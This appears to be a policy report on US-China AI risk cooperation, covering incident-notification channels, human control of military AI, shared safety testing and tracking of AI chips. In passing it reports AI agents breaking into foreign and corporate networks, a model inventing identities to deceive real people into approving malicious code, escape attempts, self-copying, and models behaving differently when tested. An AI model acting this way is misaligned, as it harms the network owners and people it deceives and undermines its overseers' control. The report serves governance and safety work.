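It also gives fairly sensible results for recent cases. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. That incident would have qualified if the service had been Chinese. The incident in which an Anthropic model invented identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved would also have qualified if any of those people had been in China. The Moonshot allegations would not qualify, because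 they concern what people did on purpose. Including them would quickly turn the channel into another place for trade complaints.

The trigger excludes failures that are contained within a laboratory. If a model tries to escape and the safeguards hold, the other country has no damage to respond to, and reporting the attempt would mostly reveal to a rival how the safeguards work. Stolen model weights are harder to classify. The United States would be unlikely to tell China that Chinese spies had stolen a model, but both countries would want to know if a criminal group had stolen one. A separate, voluntary category for thefts is probably the best that negotiators could get.

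### Who reports, and how soon

Under Bessent's description, the country whose model is involved sends the message. This rule is simple and puts the duty on the government that can telephone the developer, but it works poorly for open-weight models. If a gang in a third country runs a DeepSeek model and loses control of it, Beijing and DeepSeek may both be unaware.

The country harmed by an AI incident will also often notice it first. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later, and the Soviet Union admitted the accident only that evening. An AI channel therefore needs to give each country the right to ask about a suspected incident, as well as a duty to report its own. The 1971 agreement allows each side to request information about an unexplained nuclear incident. The health regulations go further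 and give a government 24 hours to answer, or at least acknowledge, a query from WHO.

States wrote the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months of Chernobyl. It requires them to give notice "forthwith" but sets no limit in hours. The International Health Regulations set a 24-hour limit, but it runs from when the government has assessed the event, so a government that doesn't want to report can keep assessing. China also missed the regulations' deadline for answering queries when WHO asked about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and received a reply on 3 January.

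The deadline for reporting an AI incident should therefore run from an event that officials cannot postpone. The best candidate is the moment when anyone at the developer first sees that its system has reached a foreign network, which the company's own logs will record. A first notice within six hours of that moment would be realistic. That would be too slow for a fast-moving attack, but if everyone missed a stricter deadline, both sides would learn to ignore deadlines.

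China sometimes gives notice when it isn't required to. In September 2024 it told the United States in advance that it would fire a long-range missile into the Pacific. But announcing a planned test is much less embarrassing than admitting an accident, so this is only mild evidence that China would use an AI incident channel.

### What the message contains, and whether to believe it

Most of the items that the nuclear accident convention lists for a notice also apply to an AI incident: the time and place, the kind of facility, the known or assumed cause, how the situation may develop, and what protective steps the sender has taken. For an AI agent, the "place" would be the network addresses it came from and the ones it reached. The first notice should also state whether the agent is still running, whether it may have left copies of itself, and whom to call. It can leave out the model's design,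 its training, and the instructions it was following.

Under the same convention, a government may share information in confidence, which limits how the recipient may use it. An AI channel needs a similar clause, and an understanding that a notice is not an admission of legal fault. Without these protections, a government's lawyers would edit every message, delaying the first notice by days. Confidentiality need not last long; OpenAI, for example, published its own account of the Medicare intrusion.

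Authentication is harder than it was in 1963, because an AI system can now imitate a minister's voice. A forged alert could do real damage by persuading Chinese hospitals to disconnect their networks. An effective remedy is for each side to give the other its digital signing keys in person, and for a duty officer to confirm every alert by calling back on a number exchanged beforehand. The alert's contents also help, because if the addresses and times in it match the victim's own records, the sender either ran the agent or has investigated it.

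A genuine and complete notice can still fail to reach the people who need it. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar crews like a missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on. Norway had told Moscow weeks earlier that the launch was coming, but analysts agree that the notice never reached the radar crews. They still disagree about how close Russia came to a decision.

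An AI incident alert has to reach the people who defend networks. If it stops at China's Foreign Ministry or the US Treasury, it is about as useful as Norway's 1995 letter announcing a rocket launch, which never reached Russia's radar crews. The two governments could test their channel at little expense. Each month, one side would send a harmless practice notice containing a code word, and the other would have a hospital or power company read the word back. Both governments would learn more about the channel from how long this took than from another round of talks.

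### From the laboratory to the government

All of this assumes that the government knows about the incident, which the US government may not. California's frontier AI law of 2025 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. An agent that gets into a foreign statistics service's systems may meet neither condition. Even if it does meet one, the developer reports to the state, and that law doesn't require the state to inform China.

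China's domestic rules set shorter deadlines. Since November 2025, ordinary network operators have had four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial cyberspace office, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. But the authorities wrote these rules for damage to Chinese networks, and they probably would not require a Chinese developer to report that its agent had damaged someone else's network abroad.

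At present, Beijing would probably learn quickly that it was a victim, but Washington would be slow to learn that an American company was responsible. The easiest fix is a US rule requiring developers to call a federal duty desk within an hour of discovering that one of their systems has entered a foreign network. Congress could write it into law. An administration that dislikes regulation could instead add it to the voluntary arrangement under which developers already show the government their models. This would be weaker but much quicker.

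### The Hugging Face break-in, with a Chinese victim

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for developers. Both companies are American, so the United States had no rival government to warn. Suppose the agents had instead broken into ModelScope, a similar service run by the Chinese company Alibaba. The times below are invented to show how the channel would work.

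The agents get into ModelScope, a major Chinese AI platform, at 2 am on a Saturday in San Francisco, which is 5 pm in Beijing. Nobody notices for three hours, until ModelScope's security staff see someone using rented servers in Oregon to copy files faster than a human could. The staff report it to the provincial cyberspace office within the four-hour deadline. By midnight, Chinese officials know that something automated and American is inside the platform, and a reasonable officer would suspect American intelligence.

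If the rules required only the developer's country to report, and gave other countries no right to ask, Beijing would have to wait. With a right to ask, a Chinese duty officer sends the American desk a short query with the Oregon addresses and the time of the first intrusion. Only a few American companies run agents this capable, so the desk can call all of them in an hour. One call reaches an OpenAI engineer, who checks the logs and shuts the agents down.

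If nobody asks, OpenAI's own monitoring might find the problem nine hours after the break-in, at 11 am in San Francisco. The company stops the agents and, if it has to, calls the American desk by noon. An hour later the desk sends its first notice, which reaches Beijing at 4 am on Sunday. It contains the addresses, the times, confirmation that the agents have stopped, and the phone number of an engineer who can answer questions. China's duty officer confirms receipt and passes the addresses to ModelScope, whose staff find that they match.

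The notice does not include the assurance Beijing badly wants, which is that the US government had nothing to do with the incident. The duty officer can't honestly write that, because he doesn't know what American intelligence agencies are doing that weekend and they won't tell him. The assurance has to come later, from someone senior enough to find out. If the desk sent it automatically with every notice, Beijing would soon learn to ignore it.

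Engineers on both sides should be talking directly by Sunday evening in Beijing. They need to find out whether the agents left copies on other servers, which passwords the agents took, and whether they altered any of the models that ModelScope distributes. If the agents altered a model, thousands of developers may already have downloaded it, and the problem would extend beyond the two companies to several countries. A fuller written report could follow after three days.

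Without a channel or a domestic reporting rule, OpenAI's lawyers might consider the matter over the weekend and contact the US government at 9 am on Monday. By then, Chinese officials would have had evidence pointing to the United States for 48 hours, with no explanation. They might have publicly accused the US government or retaliated against an American network. In this example, the channel would not prevent the break-in and might shorten it by only an hour or so, and most of its value would come from avoiding those two days of suspicion.

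OpenAI could have written directly to ModelScope. Companies regularly warn each other about security problems, and this is often the fastest way to get them fixed. But a company's assurance will not persuade a government that suspects another government.

### Reasons to stay silent

Incident reports reveal the sender's capabilities and weaknesses. If an American agent entered ModelScope through a previously unknown software flaw, China would learn from an honest notice that American models can find such flaws, and perhaps where this one is. Chinese law requires companies to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days, so the information might well reach the state's hackers while American systems still had the same flaw. The sender can reduce the damage by having the software's maker prepare a fix at the same time. The victim also has its own records and will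 probably work out much of what happened anyway. Secrecy is therefore a strong argument against reporting contained failures, but a much weaker one once an agent is inside the other side's network. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, and warns that distrust could slow even those.

A first notice only has to describe what has been observed, so governments can send it before they know who was behind an intrusion, which may take investigators weeks to establish. They can mark the notice as provisional and correct it later. They would have to accept that some notices will be wrong, and corrections should be as routine as alerts.

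Deception is a more serious worry, because a government could launch a deliberate attack and then report it as an escaped agent. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten intrusions from American AI agents is an accident, that Washington reports 80% of accidents, and that it sends a false accident report after 5% of deliberate attacks. When Beijing receives a notice, the chance that the intrusion was an accident rises from 10% to 64%. If Washington instead lies after 40% of its attacks, the chance rises only to 18%, which makes the channel nearly worthless.

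A channel that works well also has a drawback. On the same numbers, when no notice arrives, the chance that an incident was an accident falls from 10% to about 2%. The other government is then more likely to think the incident was deliberate, so an accident that a laboratory has failed to notice becomes more dangerous than it would have been with no channel. The right to ask is therefore very valuable, because a government that hears nothing can send a question before it draws a conclusion. Both sides should also agree that a notice never obliges the recipient to lower its defences, so that a false notice gains the sender less.

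### Which agencies would run it

Neither government has an obvious agency to run the channel. The Treasury leads the American side because Bessent leads the economic talks with China, but it doesn't run a national centre for computer emergencies. The Department of Homeland Security handles attacks on civilian networks, the FBI investigates them, a centre in the Commerce Department tests AI models, and the State Department talks to foreign governments. China divides the work among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the police, the Ministry of State Security and the Foreign Ministry. Its negotiators in New York were economic officials.

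In 2015, Obama and Xi agreed on a dialogue about cybercrime that included a hotline. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General were to lead jointly for the United States. China was to name one official of ministerial rank, with four agencies taking part. That arrangement suited twice-yearly meetings, but it didn't make any particular person responsible for answering the hotline in the middle of the night.

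In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use an existing channel, their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, for messages about cyber incidents. The centres already had staff, equipment and a routine for answering messages. The two countries also had their computer emergency teams exchange technical data, and added a direct line between senior officials in the White House and the Kremlin. The Obama administration reportedly used the centres' link in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the coming election.

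The American centre, in the State Department, could take on AI alerts from China with little preparation. Beijing would have to choose a counterpart. The Cyberspace Administration is the most practical candidate because reports from Chinese networks already reach it within hours, but the Foreign Ministry may object to another agency dealing with Washington. The desk on each side needs up-to-date telephone numbers for the laboratories and network defenders and standing permission to call them, but no authority over AI policy.

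## Promises without inspection: human control of weapons and shared testing practice

A notification channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Governments can also try to prevent accidents by promising to keep people in control of their most dangerous weapons and by comparing how they test AI models before release. The United States and China have made statements about human control and begun to talk about testing, but neither can inspect what the other does.

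### The statements of 2024 and 2026

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans need to keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) use identical wording. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before. It took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* cites reports that the Americans had to push a reluctant China.

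The promise of human control covers the decision to fire, but not the warning systems and intelligence reports that a leader relies on when making it. A president who ordered a launch because of a false AI warning that missiles would land in 12 minutes would not have broken the promise.

On 20 November 2026, Bessent described a broader understanding between Trump and Xi, and AsiaOne quotes three versions of it from the same interview. He said that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. The first version would rule out Phalanx, a gun on American warships that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, while the last would change almost nothing, since people already decide whether to start major operations.

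Beijing's account of the meeting confirms none of the three. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi makes only his general appeal to keep AI under human control, with no mention of military decisions. He had used much the same words at the White House in September, according to Moneycontrol's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026), so they are weak evidence of a new agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

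Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. Its four points, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), include a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but do not mention AI. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons when he spoke about AI.

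Washington has previously announced Chinese agreement that Beijing did not confirm. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, reports that the White House said in a May fact sheet that Trump and Xi agreed on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear programmes, but Chinese statements affirmed neither point. Beijing probably doesn't object to the general idea of human control, though. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that a Chinese delegate presented a concept of "human-centered" military AI at a summit in Spain, where both countries then refused to join the declaration. For now, the 2026 understanding is best treated as one side's account of a conversation.

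### What an unverified promise can change

Suppose an engineer in China's missile force proposes software that would launch missiles automatically if headquarters were destroyed. Before Lima, his superiors could judge the idea on military grounds alone. Now anyone involved can object that it would break Xi's promise, and the engineer would need approval from very high up. The promise changed less in the United States, where the Biden administration had already committed in its 2022 nuclear review to keeping a human in the loop.

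The promise also gives officials a standard to cite. At military talks, American and Chinese officers can ask each other how their countries maintain human control. CNAS wants experts from both sides to work out what the promise means in practice. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) suggests extending the promise to other nuclear powers and notes that France and Britain have already issued similar statements.

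A government that broke its promise would have to defend the weapon in public or hide it, and hiding it is possible. In the 1980s the Soviet Union secretly built Perimeter, a system that could pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership failed. Perimeter would arguably comply with the Lima statement, since those officers still had to decide whether to launch.

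The best-known recent unverified promise between the two countries had mixed results. In 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for about a year, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the deal. CNAS cites the episode as a reason for vigilance. A promise to keep humans in control of missile launches is even harder to check, because hacking victims can find traces of the intruder, but nobody outside a missile force can see whether its launch software requires human approval.

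The nuclear promise is nevertheless more likely to last, because few leaders want to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that there may be more room for agreement on the use of AI in nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. But if leaders would keep control anyway, the promise restrains them very little. It is probably most useful as guidance for officials several levels below them.

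### Thirteen seconds to approve a strike

In a hypothetical case, the radar of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait picks up an object 25 kilometres away, skimming the sea at 900 metres a second. It will hit the ship in about 28 seconds. The ship's software takes five seconds to classify it as a missile, and recommends shooting it down and striking the Chinese coastal battery that fired it. An interceptor needs ten seconds to reach the missile, so the captain has 13 seconds to decide on both recommendations. He approves them, and all the information he has comes from the software that made them.

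If the radar had picked up a false echo, the United States would have attacked China by accident, even though a human was fully involved and every version of Bessent's promise was kept.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in March 2003, when an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a hostile missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. By contrast, Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty during the false alarm of September 1983, had several minutes and a reason to doubt the warning, because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles.

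A human is a useful safeguard only if he has time, some information that the machine did not produce, and real permission to refuse. Governments could write these conditions into the promise. For example, to let a captain save his ship without starting a war, they could allow its defences to fire automatically at incoming missiles but require that a human have two minutes and a second, independent source of information before any strike on the other country's territory.

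Jeong and Yeo (2025) point out in *Preventing Blind Trust* that AI makes militaries more effective by letting them decide at machine speed. Armed forces would dislike a compulsory pause because it gives up some of that advantage. Yet the danger is also recognized in China, where Xiao (2026), a Beijing law professor, warns in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* that once an autonomous system escalates, its operators may have too little time to intervene.

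### What worked at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, aimed their guns at each other and sometimes collided. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which did not require either side to give up or declare any ships.

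The agreement regulates conduct that the other side can see. Ships watching each other must stay well clear. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships or shine searchlights at their bridges, and pilots may not fly mock attacks on those ships. Captains use agreed signals to show what they are about to do. Each government normally gives three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés exchange information about collisions and other incidents, and officers from both navies meet every year to review the record.

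These rules need no inspectors because the other navy sees any violation and can easily respond in kind. By American figures, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. Better relations in the 1970s probably explain part of the fall, but incidents were still far below their old level after relations had soured again. The agreement could not prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988, Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because Moscow rejected their right to sail there.

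The United States and China adopted comparable rules in 2014, but these have worked less well. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The Soviet navy sailed close to American fleets and wanted to do so safely, but China wants the American patrols to end, so it has less to gain from making them safer.

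### Drone ships and AI agents

Most of the 1972 rules would work for drone ships and aircraft, because the other side can see a breach whether or not anyone is on board. Signalling might even become easier. Under the international collision rules, a ship that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights, one above the other. As soon as its software failed, a drone boat could switch on these lights and broadcast the same message by radio. If a dozen American drones were heading for a Chinese destroyer, its captain would then have some sign of a malfunction. The captain would still prepare to fire, because an attacker could fake the signal, but would have a reason to wait as long as was safe.

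Programmers would need more exact rules than sailors did. In 1972 the Soviet side wanted fixed minimum distances and the Americans refused, so the negotiators settled for "well clear". An experienced captain knows what that means, but a programmer would need a distance in metres.

A captain's fear for his own crew does not carry over to drones. In March 2023, Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and one hit its propeller, although the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement still applied. The pilots would probably have been more careful around an aircraft with people in it. But governments also forgive the loss of a drone more easily. When Iran shot one down in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, partly because it would have killed people and the shootdown had killed no Americans.

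CNAS asks what should happen when one country's autonomous drone ship collides with the other's, and Xiao wants a dedicated channel for managing the risks of unmanned platforms. The two militaries could sensibly start at their yearly maritime safety meetings, because the officers there already discuss collisions.

An AI agent inside a computer network is much harder to cover because it has no flag or position to show who sent it. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals from members of an unofficial US-China dialogue, who worry that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave leaders minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The obvious rule is that neither country lets autonomous agents into the other's nuclear command networks. But the victim of a breach might detect it without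 being sure who was responsible, and intelligence agencies may be unwilling to give up the access. Even so, a ban covering this one target would be worth having, because a mistake there could be much worse than anywhere else.

### Which safety knowledge rivals can share

Bessent says the two countries will exchange practices for testing models before release, but Beijing has publicly agreed only to exchange views on risks and benefits. The Geneva talks of 2024 failed partly because of a similar mismatch. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) recalls that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. He thinks a second attempt is more likely to succeed because Chinese laboratories now take those risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has developed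 its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's.

Sharing definitions is the safest place to start. American and Chinese experts wrote parallel lists of AI terms for Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) so that each side knows what the other means. This is useful because the way a term is defined can make a promise meaningless. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a promise not to use one would restrict them little.

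General testing procedures are also fairly safe to share, because knowing them doesn't help anyone build a stronger model. Singer suggests discussing how to organise "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Laboratories could also compare how many attempts they give a model before concluding that it cannot do something, and how they check whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

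The details of the tests are more dangerous to share. To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, testers have to get its best performance, using carefully written prompts, extra tools and repeated attempts. The same techniques make the model more useful for everything else. Expert biology questions with correct answers could serve as a partial manual, and a developer could train on them, which would spoil the test. Singer would therefore withhold specialist knowledge in fields such as biology, as well as the methods testers use to make models reveal sensitive data.

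Two earlier studies reached compatible conclusions. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) included joint red-teaming and shared evaluations among six measures from a workshop. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) asked whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. They found shared protocols and verification research the most suitable areas for cooperation.

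Governments have previously shared the idea of a safeguard while keeping its design secret. In December 1962, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, spoke publicly about the American locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without a code. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to build its own. An AI laboratory could likewise explain that it cuts test agents off from the internet and monitors them with a separate system, without revealing how that system works.

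### What government institutes have tested together

Friendly governments already go much further. In late 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. That November, nine countries and the European Union, but not China, founded a wider network. Its members began with a trial on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, testing its general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages. A later exercise tested AI agents in areas including leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity.

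Washington has tested Chinese models without Beijing's help. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's testing centre reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. The centre could run DeepSeek's models on its own computers because the company publishes their weights. Chinese testers can't do the same with closed American models, so Beijing may suspect that exchanging results would mostly produce American criticism of Chinese products.

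A joint trial on an open-weight model that both sides already have would avoid some of this trouble. Each country's institute would run the same harmless tests, such as whether an agent stays inside a simulated network, and the two would compare results. If one institute found that the agent escaped in 2% of runs and the other found 20%, their engineers could look for the reason without either country handing over a model. Companies could also use the finished tests. A developer in Shanghai with five weeks before a rival's release might run an existing test, but would probably skip one that it had to spend three months designing.

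## Finding the chips: data centre observation, registries and location checks

Compute visibility means knowing where large numbers of AI chips are, who controls them and what they are used for. Large AI data centres are visible from orbit, so a rival can measure compute without access to the site. Governments can already find out a good deal about where the chips are, but much less about how they are used.

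### What a large training run looks like from outside

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations, a threshold American rules have used for extra duties. An H100-class chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the job takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds. To finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the developer needs about 32,000 chips. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the network, so together they draw about 45 megawatts.

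The H100 dates from 2022, and newer chips do the same work with less electricity. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centres, expects SpaceX's Colossus 2 site in Tennessee to draw 1,531 megawatts for computing capacity equal to 1.82 million H100s, or about 0.84 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so the developer would need about 13,000 of them. Huawei's chips use more power for the same computing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* estimates that the company's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia draws 170 megawatts for the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

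| Hardware | Kilowatts per H100's worth of computing | Megawatts for the 90-day run | Share of the largest site's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.4 | 45 | 4% |
| Colossus 2, as planned | 0.84 | 27 | 3% |
| Huawei Horinger | 2.1 | 67 | 6% |

The largest operating site in September 2026 was Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts. By 6 November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle had overtaken it with 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Using all of Colossus 2, the run would take under three days.

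An outsider can therefore see the building but not the training run. The developer also doesn't need a well-known site. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses of over 100 megawatts announced since early 2021, and any of them could hold three such runs at once on current chips. A developer could also hide a run in an ordinary cloud data centre without attracting attention.

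### Satellite images and power records

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so analysts can estimate its power use from the cooling equipment outside. At Colossus 2, Epoch AI counted arrays of dry coolers, which are large banks of fans, and used building plans to predict three more arrays. Together these provide about 1,390 megawatts of cooling. The forecast of roughly 1,500 megawatts assumes that the operator adds mobile coolers.

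Going from megawatts to chips is harder, because the analyst has to know which chips the data centre uses. For Colossus 2, Epoch AI could use a chip count from Elon Musk, the local utility's statement about power requests and SpaceX's filing to investors. Much less of this information is usually available for a Chinese site. On 6 November, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Horinger from 89,000 H100-equivalents to 81,000, and its count of Huawei's main AI chip there from 118,000 to 104,700. Errors of about a tenth hardly matter when comparing Horinger with Colossus 2, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at only 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. But an analyst who saw 170 megawatts and wrongly assumed Nvidia's latest chips would overestimate the computing power by a factor of 2.5.

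Utility records are also becoming less useful, because developers of the largest proposed campuses plan to generate their own power off the grid, according to Uptime Intelligence. But generators are hard to hide. In 2025 an environmental law group flew a thermal camera over an earlier Musk data centre in Memphis and found 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the company had applied for a permit for only 15. A government with better cameras could probably tell from the heat whether a site was busy or idle, but not whether it was training a model or answering customers' questions.

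Satellites are especially useful between rivals because they don't need anyone's consent, and they have corrected exaggerated fears before. In the late 1950s, some American officers feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. After satellites photographed the country, American intelligence cut its estimate in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was even lower. The photographs ended the scare, but the arms race continued, and the United States built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

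Satellite estimates of AI capacity could have a similarly mixed effect on the pressure to cut safety tests. An American developer that learns how small Horinger is has less reason to skip three months of testing, but a Chinese developer that sees the size of Colossus 2 may have more reason to, because it is even further behind than it thought.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide missiles from them. The United States and China could make the same promise about large data centres. Neither would have to admit inspectors or give up anything it owns, and each already photographs the other's territory by satellite. If one side cheated by building underground, the other would be no worse off than it is today, as long as it had kept looking.

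### Sales records and customs data

Chipmakers know how many chips they have sold, and their governments can find out by asking. But a chipmaker may not know where the chips are. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) points out that Nvidia grew rich without knowing where its chips went. It sells mostly through server makers, which sell to cloud companies, resellers and others.

Nvidia's accounts show how misleading sales records can be. In the year to January 2025, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue, while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2%. Anyone relying only on invoices would have placed about $20 billion worth of Nvidia's products, or several hundred thousand chips, in the wrong country. Customs data track physical shipments, but the standard codes group AI servers with other computers, and the data don't show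 where shipments go after clearing customs. In early December, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up in China despite the restrictions, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

The United States can collect Nvidia's sales records without any foreign government's permission, but it cannot demand Huawei's, and chips that Huawei sells inside China never pass through a foreign port. Washington can therefore use sales data to make a good estimate of how many American chips exist, but only a poor estimate for Chinese chips.

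### A register from factory to scrap

A registry would keep a file on every chip. The manufacturer would enter the chip's serial number when it left the factory, each seller would report the buyer, and each owner would report a move, failure or disposal. Most countries already register cars this way, and a registry for AI chips would be easier to start because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

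The United States may soon have legal authority for something close to a registry. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the Chip Security Act that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, would let the Commerce Department record the location and current user of each exported AI chip. The department could require anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards or distributes the chips to supply this information. It would not have to keep such a record, though, and chips inside the United States are exempt.

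A registry would miss chips sold before it began, unless their owners declared them. Owners could also evade it by reporting working chips as broken and selling them. AI chips fail often enough to make such reports plausible. While training a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips in 54 days, a rate of about 6% a year. An owner of 100,000 chips who falsely reported failures at that rate could secretly sell about 6,000 chips a year. Collecting enough for the 90-day run described above would take more than five years, but several owners working together would need much less time. An effective remedy is to keep each chip on its owner's file until the owner hands in the broken chip.

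China's main concern is who keeps the register. The United States can build a register of Nvidia's chips on its own, because American companies can make registration a condition of sale. A joint register would require China to enter Huawei's output, which would reveal the size of its domestic chip industry. China has strong reason to keep that secret while export limits are meant to hold the industry back.

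### Spot checks

Inspectors eventually have to check chips in person, but they do not need to examine every one, because a small random sample is likely to expose large-scale cheating. If an owner has sold off 5% of its chips, an inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% are gone, the chance falls to 45%, and the inspector would need to check about 300 chips to raise it back to 95%.

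Those odds depend on the sample being random and the chips being real. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act* cites a smuggling case in which the accused allegedly set out dummy servers and swapped labels. An inspector can defeat this by plugging in a laptop, sending each chip a fresh random number and having it sign the number with a secret key stored inside, which a dummy cannot do.

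In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) complained in November that the Act's inspections are "periodic", which does not mean random. Rehman disclaims legal expertise but is right about the practical point, since an owner who knows the inspection date can borrow chips for the day.

Inspectors also need the host government's permission, which China has sometimes given under pressure. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that if a government blocked checks on how local companies used American goods, those companies would face restrictions after 60 days and possibly a near-ban on importing those goods after another 60. China then began allowing checks, and that December the United States lifted restrictions on about two dozen Chinese companies. The threat worked because the companies wanted the imports badly enough, so it is weaker for chips that the United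 States already refuses to sell to China.

### Timing a signal

Location verification would let officials check where a chip is without visiting the site. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Washington think tank IAPS, defines it as verifying a chip's reported position by cryptographic or similarly secure means. A regulator could use the results to decide which sites to investigate first and to trace stolen or missing chips. Satellite navigation would be unsuitable because its signals are weak indoors and easy to fake.

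The leading method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal took at most 2.5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers in different places would narrow the chip's location to the area within range of all of them.

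If an American company's chip is in the data centre it was sold to in Johor, in southern Malaysia, its reply to the trusted server in Singapore takes a millisecond or two. The southern tip of China's Hainan island is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. The server can therefore tell Malaysia from China without very precise timing. This would be harder for a chip and server in Hanoi, which is only about 140 kilometres from China, because the server would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out.

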